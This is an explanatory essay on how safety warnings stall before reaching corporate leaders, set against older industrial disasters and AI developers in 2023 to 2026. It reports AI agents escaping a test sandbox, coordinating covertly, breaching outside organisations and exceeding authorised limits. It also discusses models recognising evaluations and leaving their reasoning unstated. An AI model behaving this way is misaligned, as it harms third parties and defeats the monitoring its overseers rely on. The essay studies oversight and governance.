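Four executives from BP and Transocean were aboard the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. They walked through the drillers' cabin while the crew was discussing a confusing test of the well's seal. In a 2011 article on executive site visits, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the executives had concentrated on everyday hazards and missed the chance to ask about the well. Site visits by leaders are a good idea,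 but these executives had not come prepared to discuss the well.

### Channels with a better record

Some reporting systems have worked well for decades. The best-known one in American aviation grew out of one airline's safety warning that never reached another airline. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned only its own pilots.

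The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report mistakes in confidence. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Staff remove names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Staff have received more than two million reports and use them to alert airlines and the FAA to hazards.

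The number of reports doesn't prove that the system prevents crashes, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The reports also can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because pilots have an extra reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed their error, and they can't report errors they never realised they had made. The system mostly deals with hazards that a chart change or a bulletin can remove, and it is much less clear whether it would help with a warning that called for stopping production.

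The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, as a model for NASA. Its headquarters learns of problems by more than one route. Contractors give recommendations in formal written papers that other experts have reviewed, and slides do not replace them. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if there are none, management has to examine the proposal critically itself. At NASA, Linda Ham had taken the absence of questions as a sign that everyone was comfortable.

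By the time *Columbia* was lost, the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is much better evidence than ten years without an accident at one plant. If the true risk had been 1 in 1,700 a year for each reactor, the Navy would have had only about a 5 percent chance of avoiding an accident for that long. But we can't tell from the record how much the reporting lines contributed, because the Navy also had strict training, conservative designs, and a director who serves for eight years and controls the technical decisions. The record also covers only reactors, not whole submarines. The Navy lost the *Thresher* and all 129 people aboard in 1963, probably after a pipe failed.

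*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examines internal hotlines at ordinary companies. It uses more than a million reports from about a thousand American public companies, supplied by a firm that runs such systems. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reports was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlement costs over the next three years.

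Their result doesn't show that the reports caused the difference. Companies where people feel free to complain may be better run in other ways, and most of the complaints and lawsuits had nothing to do with explosions or crashes. Still, it's a good reason to distrust a falling number of reports. In December 2023, Boeing's managers told the board's safety committee that employees had made fewer Speak Up reports that year than in 2022. From the number alone, a director couldn't tell whether there was less to complain about or fewer people thought complaining was worth the trouble.

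### Reports that could change a decision

Reports can be accurate, frequent and on the right subject without giving a board anything to decide. The left column of the table paraphrases reports that Boeing's directors received. The right column gives versions that would have been harder to set aside, using facts that people at Boeing had or could have collected.

| What directors heard | What might have prompted a decision |
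|---|---|
| The FAA has sent letters and notices | One instruction keeps producing violations, and rewriting it has not helped |
| Stamping errors are steady, and training continues | Training has failed for two years, and managers will try something else by June or slow the line |
| The workforce is inexperienced | On some shifts, nobody has ever done certain jobs that affect safety |
| Speak Up reports are down | Most employees we asked would, or would not, use it again |

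The versions on the right compare the problem with its history or describe what happens if the current remedy fails. They also make it harder for a director to assume that management has the problem under control.

Another way to judge a report is by how much it could change the reader's opinion. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20 percent chance that workers often remove parts without a record. Managers rate the risk "yellow", a rating they would give 90 percent of the time if the problem were widespread and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The rating should raise her estimate only to 22 percent, and she would learn little more from yellow ratings at later meetings, because managers tend to repeat them out of habit.

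Now suppose an auditor checks 20 repairs that required removing a part and finds that three have no removal record. If 10 percent of such repairs lack a record when the problem is widespread, and 1 percent do in a healthy factory, the director should now be about 98 percent sure that the problem is widespread. If all 20 had records, her estimate should have fallen to about 4 percent. The figures are invented, but the audit is useful because its result could have raised or lowered her estimate.

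The auditor has to start with the repairs, because she can't find missing removal records by checking whether the existing ones are complete.

Boeing sometimes hid objects on planes to measure how well its inspectors spotted debris. A company could test its reporting in the same way, by giving a few managers a realistic concern and checking what reached the safety committee and how it was worded. It would have to tell staff that such tests happened and use them rarely, or people might start to treat real warnings as drills.

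Boeing executives told the NTSB that a performance measure had to cross a threshold before the company analyzed it further, so Boeing tended to react to problems after they appeared. When it hired many people without manufacturing experience in 2022, it did not formally assess how that might affect quality. A board could ask for such an assessment before it approves a faster production rate.

Sometimes a physical change makes reporting less important. Boeing and Spirit have designed devices that hold the door plug in place even without its bolts. Workers won't be able to fit the cabin's side panels until the devices are engaged, and cords will keep any removed bolts hanging in plain view. In May 2025 Boeing expected to begin installing the devices on new planes in 2026, once the FAA had certified the design.

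## What reached the top at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The public knows far less about what directors heard at frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) than at Boeing. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It comes from a former director, the company's incident report, a few hearings, and emails that employees showed to reporters.

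### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the board at the time, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board beforehand and that the directors learned of the release on Twitter. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner left the board.

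On Toner's account, knowledge of the launch went no higher than the chief executive. But a launch isn't in itself a warning. OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and developers could already use a similar model. The episode suggests that the board heard little about the company's plans, but not that anyone hid a danger from it.

Toner's more serious complaint was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gives an example in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. She learned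 more than Dick Kovacevich had at Theranos because she asked for documents instead of an explanation.

Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not over product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct did not require his removal.

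The summary doesn't settle Toner's question of whether the board had received inaccurate reports about safety. A board can receive such reports and still dismiss its chief executive for reasons other than safety.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. The memo gave the directors a source of information independent of Altman, but Sutskever conceded that he got most of his material from one colleague, Mira Murati, and had not checked all of it with the people involved. The memo provides much more evidence about Altman's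 candour than about any particular hazard.

OpenAI says it told its board about one security failure. In early 2023, a hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from *The New York Times*). Executives also told the staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined later, wrote to the directors that the company's defences against foreign spies were too weak. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and said his security concerns were not the reason. He called the dismissal political.

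### Seven weeks of signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that act on their own for long periods, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence.

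| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and found a message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal system |
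| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a breach, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the incident the next day in a post it later updated several times. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

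OpenAI wrote that on 5 July the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders had found a message board eight days earlier, so knowledge of it stopped with the staff who handled the June alert, and perhaps the team that had seen a message board in May. The leaders knew only that something had compromised a system, not that there was a sign the agents were cooperating, so they repaired it as they would any security fault.

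An evaluation that asks models to break into computers will set off alarms even when nothing is wrong, so the on-call staff had some reason to treat the June alert as normal. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts were false alarms, so it's unclear how much this one should have stood out. But stopping would only have delayed a test. OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

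It has since changed the rule so that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop, much as *Columbia*'s engineers had needed to prove that pictures were necessary.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

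### The emails to executives

Executives may have had a more general warning. *The New York Times* viewed emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints its report. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said no new protections followed.

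If the report is accurate, the executives were warned and did too little, which is the sixth situation. The emails do well on the foresight test because their senders wrote them beforehand and named a specific weakness that turned out to matter. It is unclear from the published account which executives replied or how many other concerns they were receiving at the time.

Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

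At least one channel for outsiders worked badly. In September a researcher, Patrick Wardle, used OpenAI's official programme to report a flaw that could expose users' private chats. By his account, the report stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded promptly and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but an outsider without friends there might have waited much longer.

The executives had a general warning about monitoring, while staff several levels below them had specific signs that agents were misbehaving. Nothing public shows that anyone had both before 11 July. Knowledge of the danger from MCAS was similarly split at Boeing.

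### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) gives the period they covered as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in May and the week after the attack. They were also studying how the agents had behaved, so their work was unlikely to establish which managers knew what.

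Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to these limits in a letter to Altman, complaining that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and supervised their access (Casar, 2026). He listed nine questions that he said remained unanswered, including how often models had reached the internet without permission and who had assessed the models' risks before the test. Another was how many times a model had acted outside its limits in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The list did not include when Altman or the directors had learned of the earlier alerts.

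Casar also noted that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board and that not one of them had alerted a human.

### Breaches found by looking back

OpenAI's agents also got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia).

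| Who knew | Dates (Australian) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as far as the documents show | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI's security team | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The Prime Minister's office | From 19 September | |

During the longest stretch, no one had a warning that others lacked, so leaders were not uninformed in the usual sense. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, but the company found it only when it reviewed billions of runs after the Hugging Face attack. BP's unchecked computer records at Texas City were similar.

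OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but nobody told Australia until 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into the server and read files there, but called the matter a "security vulnerability". Services Australia's security staff first saw it about 36 hours later. When their chief alerted other technology executives on 14 September, he told them about "a potential vulnerability". That wording made a break-in by a foreign company's AI sound like a routine fault, and the news took another five days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

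Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

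Kwon's explanation suggests that technical staff handled the matter without involving senior executives. It is also the explanation that reflects least badly on those executives. He didn't say when he or Altman first heard of the breach.

Anthropic had a similar delay. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest breach was in April, so as much as three and a half months passed before the public heard. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #79* that both companies' agents had escaped supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so OpenAI's trouble probably prompted Anthropic's search for breaches. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had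 since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. Public accounts don't show who at Anthropic knew of the three breaches before late July, or when its directors learned of them.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. According to Nolan (2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

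### When the company did stop

OpenAI has also halted work after bad news. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage at Hugging Face. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

In September a model in training reached the internet through a flaw in the network settings. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

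In each case a finding reached a person or group with the power to stop work, and they used that power. At Texas City, executives read several studies of the refinery but kept it running. Withholding a flagship model from sale is expensive, so it is better evidence that leaders act on safety findings than a new policy would be.

It's less clear why OpenAI responded this time. Monitoring had improved, so executives got faster and more definite news than an employee's worry that something might have been missed. But by September the company also faced members of Congress, foreign governments and daily press coverage, which made ignoring a warning far riskier for its executives. According to *The New York Times*, they had put the release schedule first a few months earlier, when nobody outside was watching. If outside pressure explains the change, OpenAI may become less responsive once the attention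 fades, but there hasn't yet been a quiet period in which to check.

### What is known about the directors

Public accounts of the 2026 episodes leave the directors almost entirely out.

| Warning | Last level that knew | When directors learned |
|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring of tests, months before July | Top executives, according to the *Times* | Not public |
| Messages and internet access, about 26 May | An internal team | Not public |
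| Alert of 27 June | On-call staff | Not public |
| Compromised system, 5 July | Leaders of incident response | Not public |
| Medicare breach, by 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Not public |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | Not public | Not public |
| Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Whoever decided against release | Not public |

The last column doesn't show that the directors were uninformed. They must have known about the Hugging Face incident by 21 July, when OpenAI announced it, and they may have heard about the July compromise earlier in a routine report. The seven weeks between the sighting in May and the attack matter most, because a director's question could still have changed something then.

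OpenAI's report says that staff reported regularly to executive leadership once they understood the scale of the incident. It says the Safety and Security Committee, a group of OpenAI Foundation directors, provides independent oversight of safety and security, but its account of the response gives no date on which the committee was informed. The new procedures aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event, but the published outline of the escalation protocol has no similar deadline for telling directors. Boeing's managers were supposed to tell the company's directors about a serious incident within 24 hours.

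At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI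 also defended itself in an internal memo.

Neither side has published enough evidence to show who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, because people who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed have to guess which conversations are safe.

On 8 October the three published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) says they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, while KJZZ says it went to OpenAI's safety leadership, who are managers. If the Indian Express is right, the letter is the only warning from OpenAI's staff in 2026 that public accounts describe as going to directors, and the three sent it after losing their jobs.

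Board records may still come out in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims. At Boeing, the public learned what the directors had and hadn't heard only after the company had to hand over its files.

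## How far the lessons apply to AI developers

Until court files or hearings show what AI developers' directors heard, the older cases are the best guide to where warnings might stop before reaching them, but only if AI developers resemble NASA, BP and Boeing in the ways that mattered. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the resemblance holds. They compare AI developers with the organizations behind *Challenger*, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and find the same four conditions in all of them: production pressure, reassurance from past success, structures that keep information apart, and weak outside oversight. They also accept that they can't yet prove AI developers are drifting toward failure. Some of the mechanisms in the older cases fit AI developers much better than others.

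### Loss, proof and drift

Warnings can weaken on the way up wherever the people who run tests don't decide what to do about the results and someone in between writes the summary. AI developers meet both conditions, as OpenAI's handling of the June alert showed. The technology played no part in how that news got lost, so the lesson applies fully to AI developers.

AI may add another level to the reporting chain. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts when it looked for breaches. One person reading a transcript a minute would need more than 1,600 working years to get through 200 million, so software has to do most of the sorting. If a model selects and summarizes what staff see, uncertainty absorption begins before anyone has read the evidence.

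The burden of proof is reversed wherever people habitually carry on until somebody shows that there is danger. OpenAI's cyber test continued on 27 June for that reason, so this mechanism also applies fully to AI developers. But the remedy is harder than it was at NASA. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a developer widen access to a model only when it has positive evidence of safety, and that the power to halt a release sit with people outside the chain of command that is trying to ship it. Thiokol could have produced evidence of safety for a joint by testing it at low temperatures. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, so a strict rule might stop every release, and companies could satisfy a loose one with whatever evidence they had. The rule is easiest to apply when stopping causes little disruption, as with a test that can wait until morning.

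Normalization of deviance requires a standard to drift away from, such as NASA's O-ring design, which allowed no erosion. AI developers write their own safety policies and revise them often, so their standards could drift through revisions without anyone breaking a rule. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change.

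Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are drifting. The timing may be hard to interpret when releases come every few weeks, so the wording of the revisions would be better evidence. If rivals together released three notable models a month at random times, a revision made on any given day would have a 95 percent chance of falling within a month after a release, whatever had prompted it.

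For now, the lesson about normalization of deviance applies partly to AI developers. People can easily get used to alarms that go off in every cyber test, but the public record doesn't show AI developers repeatedly accepting one known fault in writing, as Vaughan found NASA did.

### Measures, boards and chosen ignorance

BP's injury rate misled executives because it was easy to collect, kept improving and had little to do with explosions. Test scores could mislead an AI developer's leaders in the same way if they treated a good score or an uneventful release as proof of safety. Some of these tests look for dangerous behaviour directly, which makes them better than an injury rate. But a model, unlike a corroded pipe, may behave differently when someone is testing it. The risk of being misled therefore applies fully to AI developers and may be worse for them.

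Boeing's board used to have no regular way of hearing about safety, a problem that applies only partly to AI developers. OpenAI has a board safety committee, but there could still be a gap if the company's rules required serious news to be reported only to executives. The lack of a published deadline for telling directors is consistent with such a gap but doesn't prove one. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, directors also oversee much larger businesses, so they have to divide their time between AI safety and everything else.

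The lesson about deceived boards also applies partly to AI developers. Elizabeth Holmes could mislead her directors because they had almost no other source of information and outsiders couldn't test her machine. Helen Toner's account of OpenAI's safety approvals suggests that an AI developer's directors may also depend heavily on one person, though Altman disputes her recollection and she did get the documents. Once a model is released, thousands of outsiders can test it, which makes it hard to keep up a staged demonstration. But they can't test an unreleased model or see how the company uses it internally.

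There's also a possibility that no older board faced. The hazard itself might deceive the staff who test it.

Companies have a reason for strategic ignorance when knowing something would cost them money, and safety policies can give AI developers that reason. If a policy requires costly safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, a company can delay the expense by testing late, testing weakly or defining the threshold vaguely. AI developers therefore have the same incentive to avoid information as companies in high-hazard industries. Nobody has published evidence that AI developers' leaders acted on it, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns suggests that its leaders did not.

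### When nobody knows

In the older cases, somebody near the hazard had the warning. This was true even at Three Mile Island, which Barkett and colleagues use as their example of a system too opaque for the people running it. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had described operators making the same mistake in a similar incident and had urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent no new ones.

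An AI model may be dangerous without any person knowing it. One reason is that models can recognize tests. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may do better.

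Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 situations where it thinks the stakes are real, and never when it recognizes a test. Its developer runs 1,000 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance that all 1,000 tests look clean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |

If directors had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model had this fault, a clean result in the first row should almost rule it out, while one in the last row should lower their estimate only to about 9 percent. In both cases, they would receive the same report of "1,000 tests, no failures." The evidence is only slightly weaker if the model recognizes half its tests, so directors need to know roughly how often it recognizes that it is being tested.

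Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff or monitoring software can also check it for signs of trouble. To test how far this reasoning can be trusted, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 percent of the time. A 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, warned that changes in training could make written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

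Models also now do part of the research, so an AI agent may be the first to encounter an odd result. A technician who smells ammonia will usually tell somebody, but none of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident alerted a human.

An employee of an AI developer who suspects a problem has less evidence to work with than Thiokol's engineers, who could test cold rubber in a laboratory. No settled theory connects a model's test results to the harm it might do, and each new model may be more capable than the ones that earlier tests were designed for, much as the foam that struck *Columbia* was far outside the range of the Crater formula. Employees who believe they shouldn't raise a concern without solid data will therefore stay quiet more often.

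AI developers have one advantage over NASA, which couldn't repeat a launch to see what would happen. They can run the same situation thousands of times and record everything the model writes, so they could produce far better near-miss statistics than BP ever had. AI accident statistics hardly exist, partly because companies haven't published these counts. Greg Casar was requesting such a count when he asked how often OpenAI's models had acted outside their limits in the past year.

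The public record of 2026 mostly doesn't support the view that nobody knew of the dangers, though the Medicare breach is an exception. But the record can't include dangers nobody has noticed, so it will always make the older pattern look more common than it is.

Better reporting helps when an employee knows about a danger. When the evidence is in records nobody has read, someone has to search them, and when no record would reveal the danger, only better tests can help. A board that hears no warnings can't tell which situation it is in, but it can ask what the company would expect to see if the model were dangerous, and whether anybody has looked for it. Directors should also be wary of hearing that nobody could have known, because that is the most comfortable explanation for everyone involved.

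### What AI developers have that the others lacked

One serious argument against applying these lessons to AI developers is that some of their chief executives trained as scientists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a doctorate in physics, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has one in neuroscience. Either could probably follow a technical report that most of Theranos's directors could not. But Boeing's Dennis Muilenburg was an aerospace engineer, and his training did not help him with information his staff had left out or played down.

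AI developers also tend to have fewer levels between an engineer and the chief executive. This helps only if each level passes on warnings as reliably as the levels in a longer chain. If hurried managers pass on half of what they hear, only 25 percent of warnings get through two levels, fewer than got through five in the earlier example. In the June message board case, the warning stopped at the first step, with the on-call staff, so removing every manager above them would have made no difference.

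The companies publish system cards, documents released with a model that describe its tests and known risks. NASA's contractors and Boeing never gave the public anything so detailed about a part they were still worried about. A system card lets outsiders notice a weak argument, and directors can read it too. But it mainly covers the model, and wouldn't normally include a security alert that on-call staff had decided was harmless, or an email asking who was watching the tests.

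Finally, the leaders of these companies talk openly about catastrophe. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, NASA's managers considered the booster one of their smaller worries. Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI safety know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they add that talking about safety is part of some companies' commercial identity. They argue that awareness isn't enough if the structures stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

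General concern about catastrophe is little help to a leader making a particular decision. Suppose an executive thinks her company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, during which it will carry out 50,000 large training and test runs. If the danger is spread evenly, each run carries a risk of 1 in 500,000. She can be sincerely frightened and still have no reason to stop any one of them. Now suppose one run shows signs that agents are secretly cooperating, and that such a run is 1,000 times as dangerous. Its risk is then 1 in 500, and stopping it for a day is clearly worthwhile. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the warning signs matter far more to her decision than her fear does, so she needs to be told about them.

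Openness about catastrophic risks should still help a little, since an employee may find it easier to raise a danger that the chief executive has already described in public. It could also do harm if leaders treat a specific warning as something they already knew.

### Borrowing from other industries

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers set up internal auditors who report to the board on whether the company's controls work. Schuett's earlier *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the whole three lines model to AI, with research teams as the first line. An internal auditor might have asked in June how many alerts on-call staff had dismissed and why.

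BP had internal auditors, but their 2004 warning about major hazards led only to a reminder about the Golden Rules. Internal audit can therefore get a warning past the managers responsible without ensuring that senior leaders respond well. Schuett also notes that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to spot bad practice. The people best able to judge a new model mostly work for its developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the resulting trade-offs, including how much technical information auditors need and how to combine security with independence.

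A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators adopted them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024) that AI developers write them too. A company might argue, for example, that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that its controls would stop the model if it tried.

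A safety case addresses the reversed burden of proof, because the company has to justify going ahead. It also puts assumptions in writing. A safety case for *Columbia*'s return would have had to include the claim that foam could not break the carbon-carbon panels, and somebody might have asked for the test results.

Safety cases can fail in the same way as flight reviews. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer releasing models every few weeks would be under even more pressure to copy the previous safety case. The argument that a model is incapable of harm also relies on tests that the model may recognize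 as tests.

### What the law and the accord now require

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

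The heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors that receives reports from both. The accord doesn't set a common testing method. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and aim to hold the committees' reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

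The table imagines each requirement applied to the older cases.

| Requirement | Status in December 2026 | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel, with disclosures shared with directors every quarter | In force in California; Illinois from 2027 | Quality control failures at Theranos | Thiokol's objection on the night before launch |
| Incident reports to the state | In force in California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | None of the cases before people were hurt | O-ring erosion and BP's earlier releases |
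| Yearly outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Mulloy's unreported launch constraint | Erosion that NASA had formally accepted |
| Outside auditor and board committee | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December and 31 January | Boeing's lack of a route to the board | MCAS before the Lion Air crash |

Only one of the state requirements, the anonymous channel, sends warnings to directors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that a company must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director whom the employee has accused. If that rule had applied at Theranos, it would probably have kept Holmes from seeing a complaint about her. But the company still runs the channel, and directors can disbelieve a warning, as George Shultz apparently did.

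The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule, in the text that the state Senate passed. It covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. The employee must believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An engineer who had seen agents using a message board might not have thought that this qualified.

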